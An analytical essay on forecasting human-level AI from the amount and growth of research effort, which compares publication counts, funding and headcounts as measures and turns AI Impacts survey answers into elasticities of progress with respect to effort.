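# How the size and focus of the AI research community affects forecasts of human-level AI

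## Why forecasts count researchers as well as years

Human-level AI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, and part of the difference comes from what the forecaster counts. Some forecasters take the progress of the past twenty or thirty years and project it over the years ahead. Others count what went into producing that progress, above all the number of people working on AI, and ask how much more work the rest of the way will need. Because the field has grown so much, the two methods can turn the same history into very different dates. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at 4% when he counted calendar years and at 8% when he counted researchers' work. (His definition is slightly stricter than the one above, since he also requires the AI to cost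 no more than a person would.)

Research effort is the work that people put into AI research over some period, usually measured in researcher-years. A thousand people working for one year supply a thousand researcher-years. Because some people get much more done than others, some writers prefer the quality-adjusted researcher-year, which weights each year of work by the researcher's productivity. Cumulative effort is the sum of all researcher-years up to a given date. General AI research aims at systems that are competent across many kinds of task, while narrow commercial research aims to solve one task or serve one product. A team that tunes a bank's fraud detector adds researcher-years to the field, but it is far from obvious that its work brings human-level AI any closer.

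### What a calendar year leaves out

Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick (2014) wrote that funding, quality-adjusted researcher-years and computing power are more relevant inputs to AI progress than calendar years. Their short post, *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They did not defend the claim at length, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Algorithms improve because people work on them, not because time passes, and far more work is done in some years than in others. In the database that Muehlhauser and Sinick consulted, AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, so output in 1995 was at least 64 times that of 1965, yet a forecaster who counts only calendar years gives the two years equal weight.

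Forecasting from effort requires knowing how many dollars, researcher-years and computing cycles it took, at various times, to produce the progress seen so far. Muehlhauser and Sinick had no such record, and they warned that their own counts captured the quantity of research better than its quality. A footnote adds another input, theory that AI imports from other fields such as statistics. Counts of AI researchers leave out the people who develop that theory. Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), recalls presenting a probability paper at the main international AI conference in 1991, where a questioner asked how it could be AI if it used math. Probability, which mathematicians had developed, later became standard in the field.

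There is some evidence from other technologies that effort predicts progress better than time does. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that a product's cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much anyone produces. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies by using earlier data to "forecast" later periods in the past, and Wright's law did best. But its advantage over Moore's law seems small. In a later test of the two, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better, and both usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

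Simple algebra explains the near-tie. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is proportional to e^(gt), and suppose cost falls as production to the power −w. Cost is then proportional to e^(−wgt), an exponential decline over time, which is what Moore's law predicts. As long as production grows steadily, cost data can't show which law is right, because their predictions differ only if the growth rate changes. The same is true if we replace production with research effort and cost with AI capability. Anyone who extends an exponential trend from past years therefore assumes, even without counting researchers, that whatever drove the trend will keep growing as before.

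However, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues in which performance followed Moore's law even when the number of patents did not grow exponentially, and concludes from this that the trend is independent of effort. Patents are a poor measure of effort, so I would not rely heavily on that result.

The same source also reports that, for military products in the Second World War, accumulated experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If AI followed the same pattern, the amount of research effort would account for about half of the progress and the passage of time for the other half.

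The best-known calendar trend in AI comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI agents complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They plot this trend against dates, but they name computing power and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research, and they expect limits on computing to slow the trend somewhat.

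Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the length of tasks AI can complete depends on training compute and on algorithms, and that algorithms improve with the computing power available for experiments. Because task length and computing power have both grown at constant rates, halving the growth rate of computing power in their model also halves that of task length. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, has since estimated that task length has doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward, so both dates now look late. A faster trend would also bring AI closer to month-long tasks before the slowdown begins.

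The main version of this model contains no researchers, because it treats computing power as the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power slows the trend by about 45%, compared with 50% in the version without them. Staff growth therefore offsets only a little of the slowdown, and how much it offsets depends on their estimate of how far people can substitute for machines in research.

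### Brundage's proposal

In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage noted that benchmarks show what a system can do at one moment, while extrapolation needs a dynamic model that includes time or some measure of effort. Because people design the algorithms, he argued, forecasters should assess the scale and quality of their work. He suggested measuring it in Muehlhauser and Sinick's quality-adjusted research years, or by funding, which clean energy modelers had already used as an approximation. Researchers could then compare effort with historical rates of progress and try to work out what caused what.

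Brundage also considered how much human help a finished system needs, with more help indicating less progress. DeepMind's DQN program reached human-level play on a wide range of Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or pointing out the visual features that mattered. The same scores would have been less impressive if a graduate student had tuned it for each game. This complicates any count of researchers, because years spent fitting an existing method to each new customer's problem add to the total, even though the need for that work is a sign that the method is not very general.

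Brundage wanted the model to include hardware as a separate variable, partly because faster machines let researchers run more experiments in a given time. The progress made in a researcher-year can therefore vary even if the researcher's talent stays the same. He also noted the common view that sub-fields such as vision had advanced quickly while integrated, generally intelligent systems had not, so a model must account for the difficulty of combining abilities in one system. His paper lists the components of a model but gives no equations or estimates, and most of the work lies in determining how those components interact.

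### A worked example

Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance to its goal in 20 years. Hanson guessed 5–10% for his own part of AI. At a constant pace of half a percentage point a year, the remaining 90 points would take 180 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) uses this kind of calculation and states its assumption that AI progresses at the average rate people have observed so far.

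Now suppose that effort grew 10% a year over those 20 years and will keep growing at that rate, and that the pace of progress is proportional to effort. Take today's effort as one unit per year. Twenty years ago it was 1/1.1^20, or about 0.15. With continuous growth, the 20 years contain (1 − 0.149)/0.0953 = 8.9 units of effort, where 0.0953 is the natural logarithm of 1.1. Those 8.9 units produced the first 10% of progress, so the other 90% will require nine times as much, or 80.4 units. Over the next T years the field will supply (1.1^T − 1)/0.0953 units. Setting that equal to 80.4 gives 1.1^T = 8.66, so T is 22.7 years.

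Progress may grow less than in proportion to effort, since researchers duplicate one another's work and tend to find the easy ideas first. Economists call the percentage change in an output when an input changes by one percent an elasticity. Proportional progress has an elasticity of 1. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of effort, the elasticity is ½, and a 10% rise in effort speeds progress by only 4.9%. The past 20 years then contain 12.9 years' worth of progress at today's pace, the remaining progress would take 116 years at that pace, and the same steps give a forecast of 39.4 years.

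The answer also depends on what effort did before today:

| Effort over the past 20 years and afterwards | Years left, elasticity 1 | Years left, elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat throughout | 180 | 180 |
| Grew 10% a year, stops growing now | 80 | 116 |
| Flat until now, then grows 10% a year | 30 | 47 |
| Grows 10% a year throughout | 23 | 39 |

A field that had been growing would need far less than 180 years even if hiring stopped today, because its current pace would be faster than its average over two decades.

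A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the research effort is and how fast it is growing. In this example the size cancels out and only the growth rate matters, but size does matter when estimating the effect of a given number of new people. A thousand recruits would enlarge a field of 10,000 by 10% but a field of 100,000 by only 1%. Growth is hard to measure. Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers, let alone one that controlled for quality, and the indirect measures he collected ranged from 3% to 21% a year. With an elasticity of 1, the answer in the example is 55 years at 3% growth and 12 years at 21%.

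Past dates cannot easily separate how fast effort grew from how strongly progress responds to it (the elasticity), because the calculation uses only the product of the two. For example, 5% growth with an elasticity of 1 gives almost the same answer as 10% growth with an elasticity of ½. Evidence on whether progress sped up does help. If effort grew 10% a year, about 7.2 of the 10 points should have come in the second decade with an elasticity of 1, and about 6.2 with an elasticity of ½. Hanson had noticed no acceleration in his area, but 67% of the respondents to a 2016 survey that AI Impacts analyzed said that theirs was accelerating.

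If Hanson's impression was right even though effort was growing, then either the extra researchers made no difference or the problems grew harder about as fast as the field grew. The second explanation does not justify the 180-year forecast, because if difficulty kept rising at that rate, the field would have to grow to 28 million times its present size to keep the pace steady for 180 years.

The forecast also depends on whether the share of effort that bears on general AI changes. If general research was always a fifth of the total and stays there, that fifth produced the first 10% and will produce the rest on the same schedule. With 10% growth and an elasticity of 1, doubling the share today cuts the wait from 23 years to about 17, and halving it stretches the wait to 29. Hanson doubted that even an ideal mix of theory and application, and of general and specific work, would make the field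 progress more than twice as fast. If he was right, better focus could save at most about six years here, much less than the 17-year difference between the forecasts for the two elasticities. Even six may be too many, since the calculation leaves out any contribution from narrow commercial work, some of which pays for computers or yields methods that general systems later use.

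## Estimating research effort from publications and funding

Nobody keeps an official count of AI researcher-years, so forecasters infer them from other data. They usually count papers, because publicly searchable databases of them go back decades. The main alternative is to divide government and company spending on AI research by the cost of a researcher. Staff numbers provide a rough check on both methods. Each method requires assumptions to convert its data into researcher-years, and these assumptions cause much more error in estimates of the field's size than in estimates of its growth.

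### What counts as an AI paper

The simplest way to identify AI publications is to search for phrases from a list. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 phrases that working groups at the OECD had drawn up. It counted a publication as AI if at least one phrase appeared in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 3.1 million. A different list might have selected a rather different set of publications. When the team compared the OECD's phrases with a list that other researchers had published, only 25 of the 214 had an exact match and 113 had no match.

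In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues started their list of search terms with a few obvious ones, such as "machine learning". They then took papers from four categories of arXiv, a server where researchers post work before formal publication, and trained a program on them to find words that appear in similar contexts. For each starting term, they kept the ten closest words. AI specialists removed words that would catch the wrong papers ("ML" is also an abbreviation for millilitre) and added others, and the team repeated the process twice. Nearly 9% of the papers in their data for 2022 counted as AI papers by this method. But they wanted to include every paper that engages with AI in any way, so a philosopher's article on AI ethics counts the same as a paper presenting a new learning algorithm.

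A forecaster can count the papers published at a fixed set of venues instead of searching for phrases. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 90 accepted papers for 1987, the first year of NeurIPS, which is now the largest machine learning conference. NeurIPS (2025) reports 5,290 for 2025, which is growth of 11% a year. These papers almost certainly belong to the field. However, the count depends partly on how many papers the organisers accept, and any fixed list of venues goes out of date. For example, a list made before 2013 would omit ICLR, which first met that year and now has the second-highest attendance.

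The remaining option is to sort the papers with software. Researchers who post on arXiv choose a subject category for each paper, so a forecaster can train a classifier on those papers and use it to label millions of others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, uses a program that compares each title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computer science topics. The program looks for exact matches, then for related topics, and finally discards results that fit badly with the rest. It finds about 258,000 AI papers from 2024 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, up from 102,000 in 2013. They make up 40.9% of all computer science publications in the catalogue.

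The choice of test changes the totals a lot. More than half of the papers that Hajkowicz and colleagues found date from 2017–2021, which is over 310,000 a year. *The state of global AI research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the total for 2017–2022 at 1.2 million, or only 200,000 a year, although its period runs a year later. ETO counts articles with an English title or abstract. Its current country tables list 459,932 articles from China for 2019–2024, 25% of the world's output. That implies a world total of about 1.85 million, or 310,000 a year.

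One piece of work can appear several times, as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article. Analysts therefore merge the versions, usually by matching titles, authors and identifiers, but this never catches every duplicate. Stanford HAI's 2024 counts for journals, repositories, conferences and other outlets add up to roughly 264,000, about 6,000 more than its total, perhaps because some papers are still counted under two headings. Double counting is much worse for submissions. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the 21,575 papers it received in 2025, and many of the other 16,000 will have been submitted to another conference and counted again there.

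Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) uses figures from the Georgetown center that count a paper by an American and a Japanese author once for each country. Adding up the country totals therefore overstates the world total, and the error grows as international collaboration becomes more common.

### From papers to researcher-years

A forecaster can also count the people who wrote the papers, but this is difficult because one person may publish under two spellings of a name and thousands of people may share the same name. AAAI, which runs one of the oldest AI conferences, counted over 75,000 different people behind the nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting, or about 2.6 people per paper. If that ratio held for the whole literature, the 258,000 papers of 2024 would have had about 670,000 authors. This is probably too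 many, because a researcher with papers at three conferences would be counted three times.

An author count also gives a radiologist who spent a week on one paper the same weight as someone who works on AI full time. To convert authors to researcher-years, the forecaster has to guess what share of the year the average author spends on AI research. If the share is a third, 670,000 authors supply about 220,000 researcher-years.

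Fractional authorship avoids the problem of names. Each paper has a weight of one, which its authors divide equally, so someone who writes one paper alone and another with three colleagues receives 1.25. Across the field, the fractions add up to the number of papers, so the forecaster only has to guess how much work a paper takes. At one researcher-year per paper, the field did 258,000 researcher-years of work in 2024. At six months per paper the total is 129,000, and at two years it is 516,000.

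Few researchers record how long a paper took them, and a large experiment must take far longer than a workshop note, so even a careful count of papers leaves the size of the field uncertain by a factor of about four.

### Fitting a growth rate

To estimate growth, a forecaster usually fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of the yearly count. If the line's slope is b, the count is multiplied by e^b each year. With only two dates, the forecaster can calculate the average growth rate from the ratio of the two counts. Stanford HAI's total rose 2.53-fold in eleven years, and the eleventh root of 2.53 is 1.088, so the number of papers grew by an average of 8.8% a year. In the last of those years it grew only 6.3%.

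When growth is uneven, the estimated growth rate depends on the years chosen. Attendance at NeurIPS rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 registrants in 2025. Calculated from those two years alone, growth was 22% a year. Fitting a line to all sixteen years gives 24%, partly because the online meeting of 2020 attracted 22,823 people. From 2019, the last meeting before the pandemic, to 2025, growth was 12.5% a year.

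Other databases show faster growth than Stanford's. ETO found that annual output rose 121% between 2017 and 2022, or 17% a year. In Hajkowicz and colleagues' data, growth averaged 26% a year from 2017 to 2021 and 17% a year before that. In the previous section's worked example, with progress proportional to effort, the field has 25 years to go if effort grows 8.8% a year, 14 if it grows 17%, and 10 if it grows 26%.

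Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Stanford counts AI papers within computer science, while the other two also count papers from the rest of science, where AI methods are spreading quickly. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, researchers published nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of all AI research. The number published each year grew 213% over that period, or 26% a year. The number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences also grew 26% in 2025, according to a United Nations University summary of the AI Index. A forecaster of human-level AI would presumably want to exclude most of these papers.

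However, a single applied field can have little effect on the overall growth rate. If AI research as a whole grew 17% a year from 2019 to 2024, it would still have grown 16% a year without the medical papers. Applied work could explain the difference between Stanford's 8.8% and ETO's 17% only if it made up a much larger share of the total than medicine alone. The two estimates also cover different periods, and ETO's covers the years when deep learning was spreading fastest.

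### The counts of 2014

Muehlhauser and Sinick faced the same difficulties with older data. They mostly estimated the size of AI relative to computer science rather than in absolute numbers. Their main source was the database Microsoft Academic Search, which listed machine learning, computer vision, and natural language and speech separately from artificial intelligence, so they gave most figures both with and without these neighbouring fields.

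| Measure | AI as a share of computer science | With neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 10% | 20% |
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

Several other measures also came out near 10%. AI work had won six of the 46 Turing Awards (13%), the best-known prize in computer science, and the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society had 8% as many members as its Computer Society. Muehlhauser and Sinick concluded that AI was about a tenth of computer science. They took the share of prizes as a sign that research quality was similar in the two fields, although six awards are weak evidence for this.

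The 63% figure for organisations doesn't fit the others. Muehlhauser and Sinick called it a puzzle, gave it little weight, and suspected that the database counted organisations less consistently than papers. A simpler explanation for part of the mismatch is that a university with one AI paper counts as much as one with a thousand, so a field spread thinly over many places looks large. The 192% presumably counts the same organisations several times, once under each heading.

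Until 1995, AI publications doubled every five years or less, which means they grew by at least 15% a year. Between 1995 and 2010 they grew by about 50% every five years, or 8.4% a year, which is very close to the 8.8% a year in Stanford HAI's figures for 2013–2024. By these two counts, the deep learning boom hardly changed the growth rate of AI papers. AI's share of computer science rose from 10% to 41%, but some of that rise must come from the change of database, since Stanford's classifier includes machine learning and vision. The share in the older data was already about 20% when those fields were included.

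The best proxy Muehlhauser and Sinick had for growth in the number of AI researchers was the growth of all researchers in OECD countries, 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005, which they described as very weak. They also quoted the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who estimated in 1961 that science doubles about every 15 years. His measures of higher-quality science doubled every 20 years (3.5% a year), and those of lower-quality science every 10 (7.2% a year). If AI follows the same pattern, a count that treats all papers alike will overstate the growth of quality-adjusted researcher-years.

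### Why a constant error leaves growth intact

Suppose a method always records c times the true number of researcher-years, N. If c is 2, the estimate of the field's size is double the true size. The measured growth from year 1 to year 2 is cN₂/cN₁ − 1. The c cancels, so the growth rate is right even though both counts are wrong. The ratio of future effort to past effort is right for the same reason, which is why the worked example did not depend on the field's size.

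Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but most are personal experiments that nobody else looks at. Only 206,880 have at least ten "stars" (users' bookmarks). The larger total is about 27 times the smaller, but Stanford reports that both have grown similarly.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) relates AI progress to computing power and labour over five decades. The US census has no category for AI researchers, so the paper uses the number of people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists, which is far too many. It relies on this number being too high by a constant factor. In its model, output equals a constant times computing power to the power 0.2 times labour to the power 0.8. If the labour figure is always ten times too high, the labour term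 is 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times too high, and the fitted constant shrinks to compensate.

Muehlhauser and Sinick gave a related argument for comparing AI with computer science. Suppose a database overstates AI by a factor F₁ and computer science by a factor F₂. The ratio of the two counts is then off by F₁/F₂, which they expected to be closer to 1 than F₁ is, because many of the same flaws affect both fields. Their expectation is plausible for papers and journals, but the figure for organisations shows that it can be badly wrong.

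All of this assumes that c, the amount the method counts per researcher, stays constant. If true effort grows at a rate g and c grows at a rate d, measured growth is (1 + g)(1 + d) − 1. For example, if effort grows 8% a year and c grows 5% a year, measured effort grows 13.4% a year. Over ten years, effort would appear to grow 3.5-fold when it had actually grown 2.2-fold.

Douglas and Verstyuk's assumption looks doubtful on this point. They report that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, and infer that the share of computing devoted to AI grew. The share of computer scientists who work on AI has very likely grown too. If so, the census category understates the growth of AI labour, even if it tracked that growth well in earlier decades.

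Definitions can also change without much notice. The 2025 edition of the Our World in Data series covered publications in English and Chinese, including books and theses, for 2014–2022. The 2026 edition covers 2016–2024 and includes only articles with an English title or abstract. Someone who combined the 2014 and 2015 figures from the 2025 edition with later figures from the 2026 edition would see a false or exaggerated slowdown.

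A less obvious problem with phrase lists is that the vocabulary of AI changes. Duede and colleagues designed their list for current methods, and they start their analysis in 1985 because the rule-based systems of earlier decades had a very different vocabulary. Even so, such a list will tend to miss a larger share of older papers than of recent ones, which makes growth look faster than it was.

### Papers that researchers don't write, and papers they don't publish

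Of the sources of error that grow with the field, company research is the most important. In Stanford HAI's data, industry produced 11.5% of the AI papers with a known affiliation in 2024. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while its share of notable new models kept rising. Companies are probably leaving more of their best work unpublished, although citations to recent papers are still accumulating and the ranking may change. If so, paper counts miss a larger share of the total effort each year, and the missing work is unusually productive.

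ETO's company tables show that paper counts have little to do with a firm's standing in AI. From 2019 to 2024, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electric utility, published 1,834 AI articles and Meta published 1,746, but Meta's articles received about eleven times as many citations on average. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most articles.

Each paper may also take more work than it used to. Muehlhauser and Sinick mention longer training and the growing number of co-authors per paper as signs that output per researcher has fallen across science. If each AI paper takes 2% more labour every year, 8.8% annual growth in papers means 11% annual growth in researcher-years. Counting authors instead of papers would correct for this if every author did real work, but it would overestimate effort where teams add names as a courtesy.

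AI-written papers push the numbers up. In 2026 the NeurIPS (2026) organisers decided to ask for evidence of substantial human engagement from 123 submissions to the track for position papers, 12.7% of the total. Position papers argue for a view and usually need no experiments, so they are easier to generate than most research, and the organisers' suspicion proves nothing about any one submission. But AAAI reviewed nearly twice as many papers for its 2026 meeting as for the one before, and the number of AI researchers certainly did not double in a year. Resubmissions and a surge of interest from China probably explain part of the increase. Writing tools may explain another part, and a forecaster who reads the increase as new researcher-years will be badly misled. (How to count AI systems that do research themselves is a separate matter, which arises in forecasts of automated research.)

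### From money to researcher-years

Suppose a funder spends M on research in a year, a share s of it goes to pay, and one researcher costs w per year. The money then pays for sM/w researcher-years.

Muehlhauser and Sinick estimated M for one public funder, the US National Science Foundation. In 2011 the foundation had $636 million for computer science, of which $169 million went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division. Robust Intelligence, one of the division's three programmes, corresponded most closely to AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick had no separate figure for this programme, so they assumed it received a third of the division's money, or $56 million, which is 9% of the foundation's computer science funding. They did not look into military funders, companies or other countries.

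If 80% of the $56 million went on pay and the average person on a grant, often a graduate student, cost $100,000 a year, the programme paid for about 450 researcher-years. If the average cost was $150,000, it paid for about 300. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 75,000 people who submitted papers to a single conference in 2026, and they are little help in estimating AI research now, when companies do most of the expensive work.

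The growth of the division's budget is more informative. It rose 530% between 1996 and 2011, or 13% a year, but some of the increase only covered higher salaries. Assuming the cost of a researcher rose 4% a year, a normal rate for the period, the number of researcher-years grew by 1.131/1.04 − 1, or 8.7% a year. This is close to the 8.4% annual growth of AI publications over nearly the same period. The match may be a coincidence, since assuming 3% or 5% instead would give 9.8% or 7.7%, and one division of one agency may not grow at the same rate as the whole field.

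Over longer periods, a general wage index may be good enough for this correction. Douglas and Verstyuk found that real wages in computing occupations have kept a constant premium over average wages since 1970. Assuming the same for a handful of laboratories that compete for the same few hundred people is risky, because bidding up one another's salaries raises research spending without increasing the number of researchers.

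### Company spending and the price of computing

For companies, the main difficulty is estimating what share of research spending goes on pay. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that pay makes up about 80% of value added in the US industry for scientific research and development services. Applying this figure to an AI company's research budget would be a mistake, because value added excludes whatever a firm buys from other firms, including rented computing. A laboratory could spend most of its budget on cloud computing and still have a labour share of 80% by this measure.

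Estimates of the number of researchers based on funding depend heavily on the assumed share of the budget spent on pay and the assumed cost per researcher. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research and pays $500,000 per researcher employs 16,000 researchers if 80% of the budget goes on pay, but 4,000 if 20% does. If 20% goes on pay and each researcher costs $1 million, it employs 2,000.

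Growth estimates based on funding are also unreliable because computing has become a larger share of spending. Stanford HAI reports that frontier companies' spending on computing has risen significantly from year to year and that the large cloud providers have accelerated their capital spending. Suppose a company's research budget grows 50% in a year, the share spent on pay falls from 40% to 32%, and pay per researcher rises 10%. The number of researchers then grows by only about 9% (1.5 × 0.8 / 1.1 ≈ 1.09). A forecaster who looked only at the budget would estimate that research effort grew 50%, more than five times as much.

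The extra computing power should enter the forecast as a separate input, as Brundage proposed for hardware, because converting it into an equivalent number of researchers hides what the money bought. A salary pays for one year of work, while a data centre lasts several years and may serve customers for much of that time, so the two need different accounting. Douglas and Verstyuk account for the longer lifespan by adding up past investment in computers and subtracting depreciation each year.

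Total AI investment is an even worse measure of research effort. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite $40 billion in private AI investment in 2020, but companies also spend investors' money on sales staff, offices and acquisitions. Private totals also omit some public money. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese government guidance funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but the total doesn't show how much of it paid for research.

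### Counting people directly

Headcounts depend as much as the other measures on who counts as a researcher, though they seem to avoid these conversions. Muehlhauser and Sinick cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 26,700 computer and information scientists in the United States. They also found that the main American computing association's AI group had "more than 1,000 members", and said that such figures did not form a coherent picture.

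Private databases give much higher numbers. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than eight times the Bureau's older figure for all computer scientists. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, datasets and new models. India follows with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The 21 countries in the chart, which leaves out China, total about 523,000. Health care and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms, so many of these people probably apply AI to other subjects or work on it part of the time.

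Another problem with profiles on professional networking sites is that people write their own job titles. When "AI engineer" becomes a desirable title, some data analysts and programmers will adopt it without changing what they do, and the field will seem to grow faster than it has. A stricter measure is the number of people whom conferences trust to review research. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, which can serve as a lower bound for the number of active machine learning researchers, though only a rough one because conferences under pressure also recruit inexperienced reviewers.

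Staff growth at the frontier laboratories, such as the 60% a year that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, is far higher than any of the long-run growth rates for papers. It cannot represent growth in the whole field, because a company's headcount includes people who do no research, and a scientist who leaves a university for OpenAI increases the company's staff without increasing the number of researchers worldwide.

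Estimates of growth in research effort depend on how much weight a forecaster gives to staff at frontier laboratories. Suppose the field does 250,000 researcher-years of work, of which 5,000 come from frontier laboratories growing 60% a year and the rest from places growing 8%. Total effort then grows about 9% a year. If one researcher at a frontier laboratory contributes as much as twenty elsewhere, quality-adjusted effort grows 23% a year, at least until the rapid hiring ends. Nobody has measured that ratio, and twenty may be far too high or too low. The ratio affects the result more than most choices of database do, and it is the main reason to doubt that the modest growth in papers reflects growth in the effort that leads to more capable systems.

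The table lists each measure and its latest value. The last column gives the likely error in using that measure to estimate the growth of total researcher-years in AI.

| Measure | Latest value | Growth per year | Likely error in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 258,000 in 2024 | 8.8% (2013–2024), 6.3% in 2024 | Too low if companies publish less or papers take more work |
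| AI articles in English (ETO) | 1.2 million over 2017–2022 | 17% (2017–2022) | Too high, because it includes many applied papers |
| Papers with AI phrases, all fields (Hajkowicz and colleagues) | 3.1 million over 1960–2021 | 26% (2017–2021) | Too high, for the same reason |
| Papers reviewed for the AAAI conference | 23,000 for 2026 | Nearly 100% in one year | Much too high, from resubmissions and probably AI writing tools |
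| Registrants at NeurIPS | 26,400 in 2025 | 22% (2010–2025), 12.5% since 2019 | Too high if the conference gained ground on others |
| US science foundation's budget for intelligent systems (Muehlhauser and Sinick) | $169 million in 2011 | 13% (1996–2011) | Too high, because pay rose |
| AI authors and inventors in the US (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 in 2025 | No comparable rate | Size too high, because many work on AI part-time |
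| OpenAI's staff (Whitfill and colleagues) | No comparable total | 60% | Much too high for the field, possibly too low a weight for quality |

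## What AI researchers say about effort, funding and dates

Counts of papers, people and money show roughly how fast research effort is growing, but not how much that growth speeds up AI progress. One way to find out is to ask researchers. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences. It asked how much progress depends on effort and funding, and when they expected human-level AI.

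### How much progress half the effort would have cost

In the main question, as worded in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), participants imagined that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, as if there had been 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000, and estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected. In other questions, they imagined half the funding, half the work on training datasets or half the progress in algorithms. For hardware, they imagined that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Each person answered three of the five questions, chosen at random.

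The median answer for researcher effort was 30% less progress, the smallest reduction among the five factors. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions, and the median for researcher effort was 25% less.

A forecaster can turn these answers into elasticities. Suppose progress is proportional to effort raised to the power e, where e is the elasticity. Halving effort then leaves 0.5^e of the progress. If that means losing 30% of progress, 0.7 remains, so e is ln 0.7 / ln 0.5, or 0.51. The 2022 answer gives 0.42. In the earlier worked example, this difference lengthens the wait from 39 years to 45.

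| Input cut by about half | Answers, 2016 | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 | Elasticity, 2016 | Elasticity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fall in hardware cost | 64 | 50% | 60% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Work on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Funding | 68 | 40% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Algorithmic progress | 59 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

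The hardware figures depend on how one measures the cut to hardware progress. The elasticities in the table use a logarithmic scale, on which the hypothetical fall in computing costs is 54% as large as the real one. But the smaller fall would also have left computing four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was. If the cut is measured by that final price instead, the elasticity for 2016 is 0.5, almost the same as for researchers. Hardware may therefore look more important than researchers partly because the hypothetical cut to hardware was larger.

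Using 0.51 in a forecast means assuming that doubling the field has the reverse effect of halving it, so that twice the effort gives 43% faster progress. It also means assuming that new researchers are as good as existing ones, because the question specified equal quality. If a growing field has to recruit weaker people, each doubling of the headcount adds less. It is also unclear from the question what happens to the missing researchers' computers. If the remaining 500 people take them over, each can run twice as many experiments, which partly offsets the loss.

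The unit of progress matters even more. AI Impacts told participants to think of progress "as you naturally conceive of it", so they may have used very different units. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months, which would be about 17 doublings over ten years. To a participant who counts doublings, 30% less progress would mean 12 instead of 17, leaving AI three years behind where it would have been. The delay would be less than four months if the participant meant that tasks would be 30% shorter. Only the first reading gives an elasticity that a forecaster can apply to an exponential trend.

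The median is also imprecise because it comes from only 71 answers. If the answers are sorted by size, its 95% confidence interval runs from about the 27th to the 44th. Since people favour round numbers, that interval could plausibly stretch from 20% to 50%, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.3 and 1. The change from 30% to 25% between the two surveys is therefore weak evidence that researchers changed their minds.

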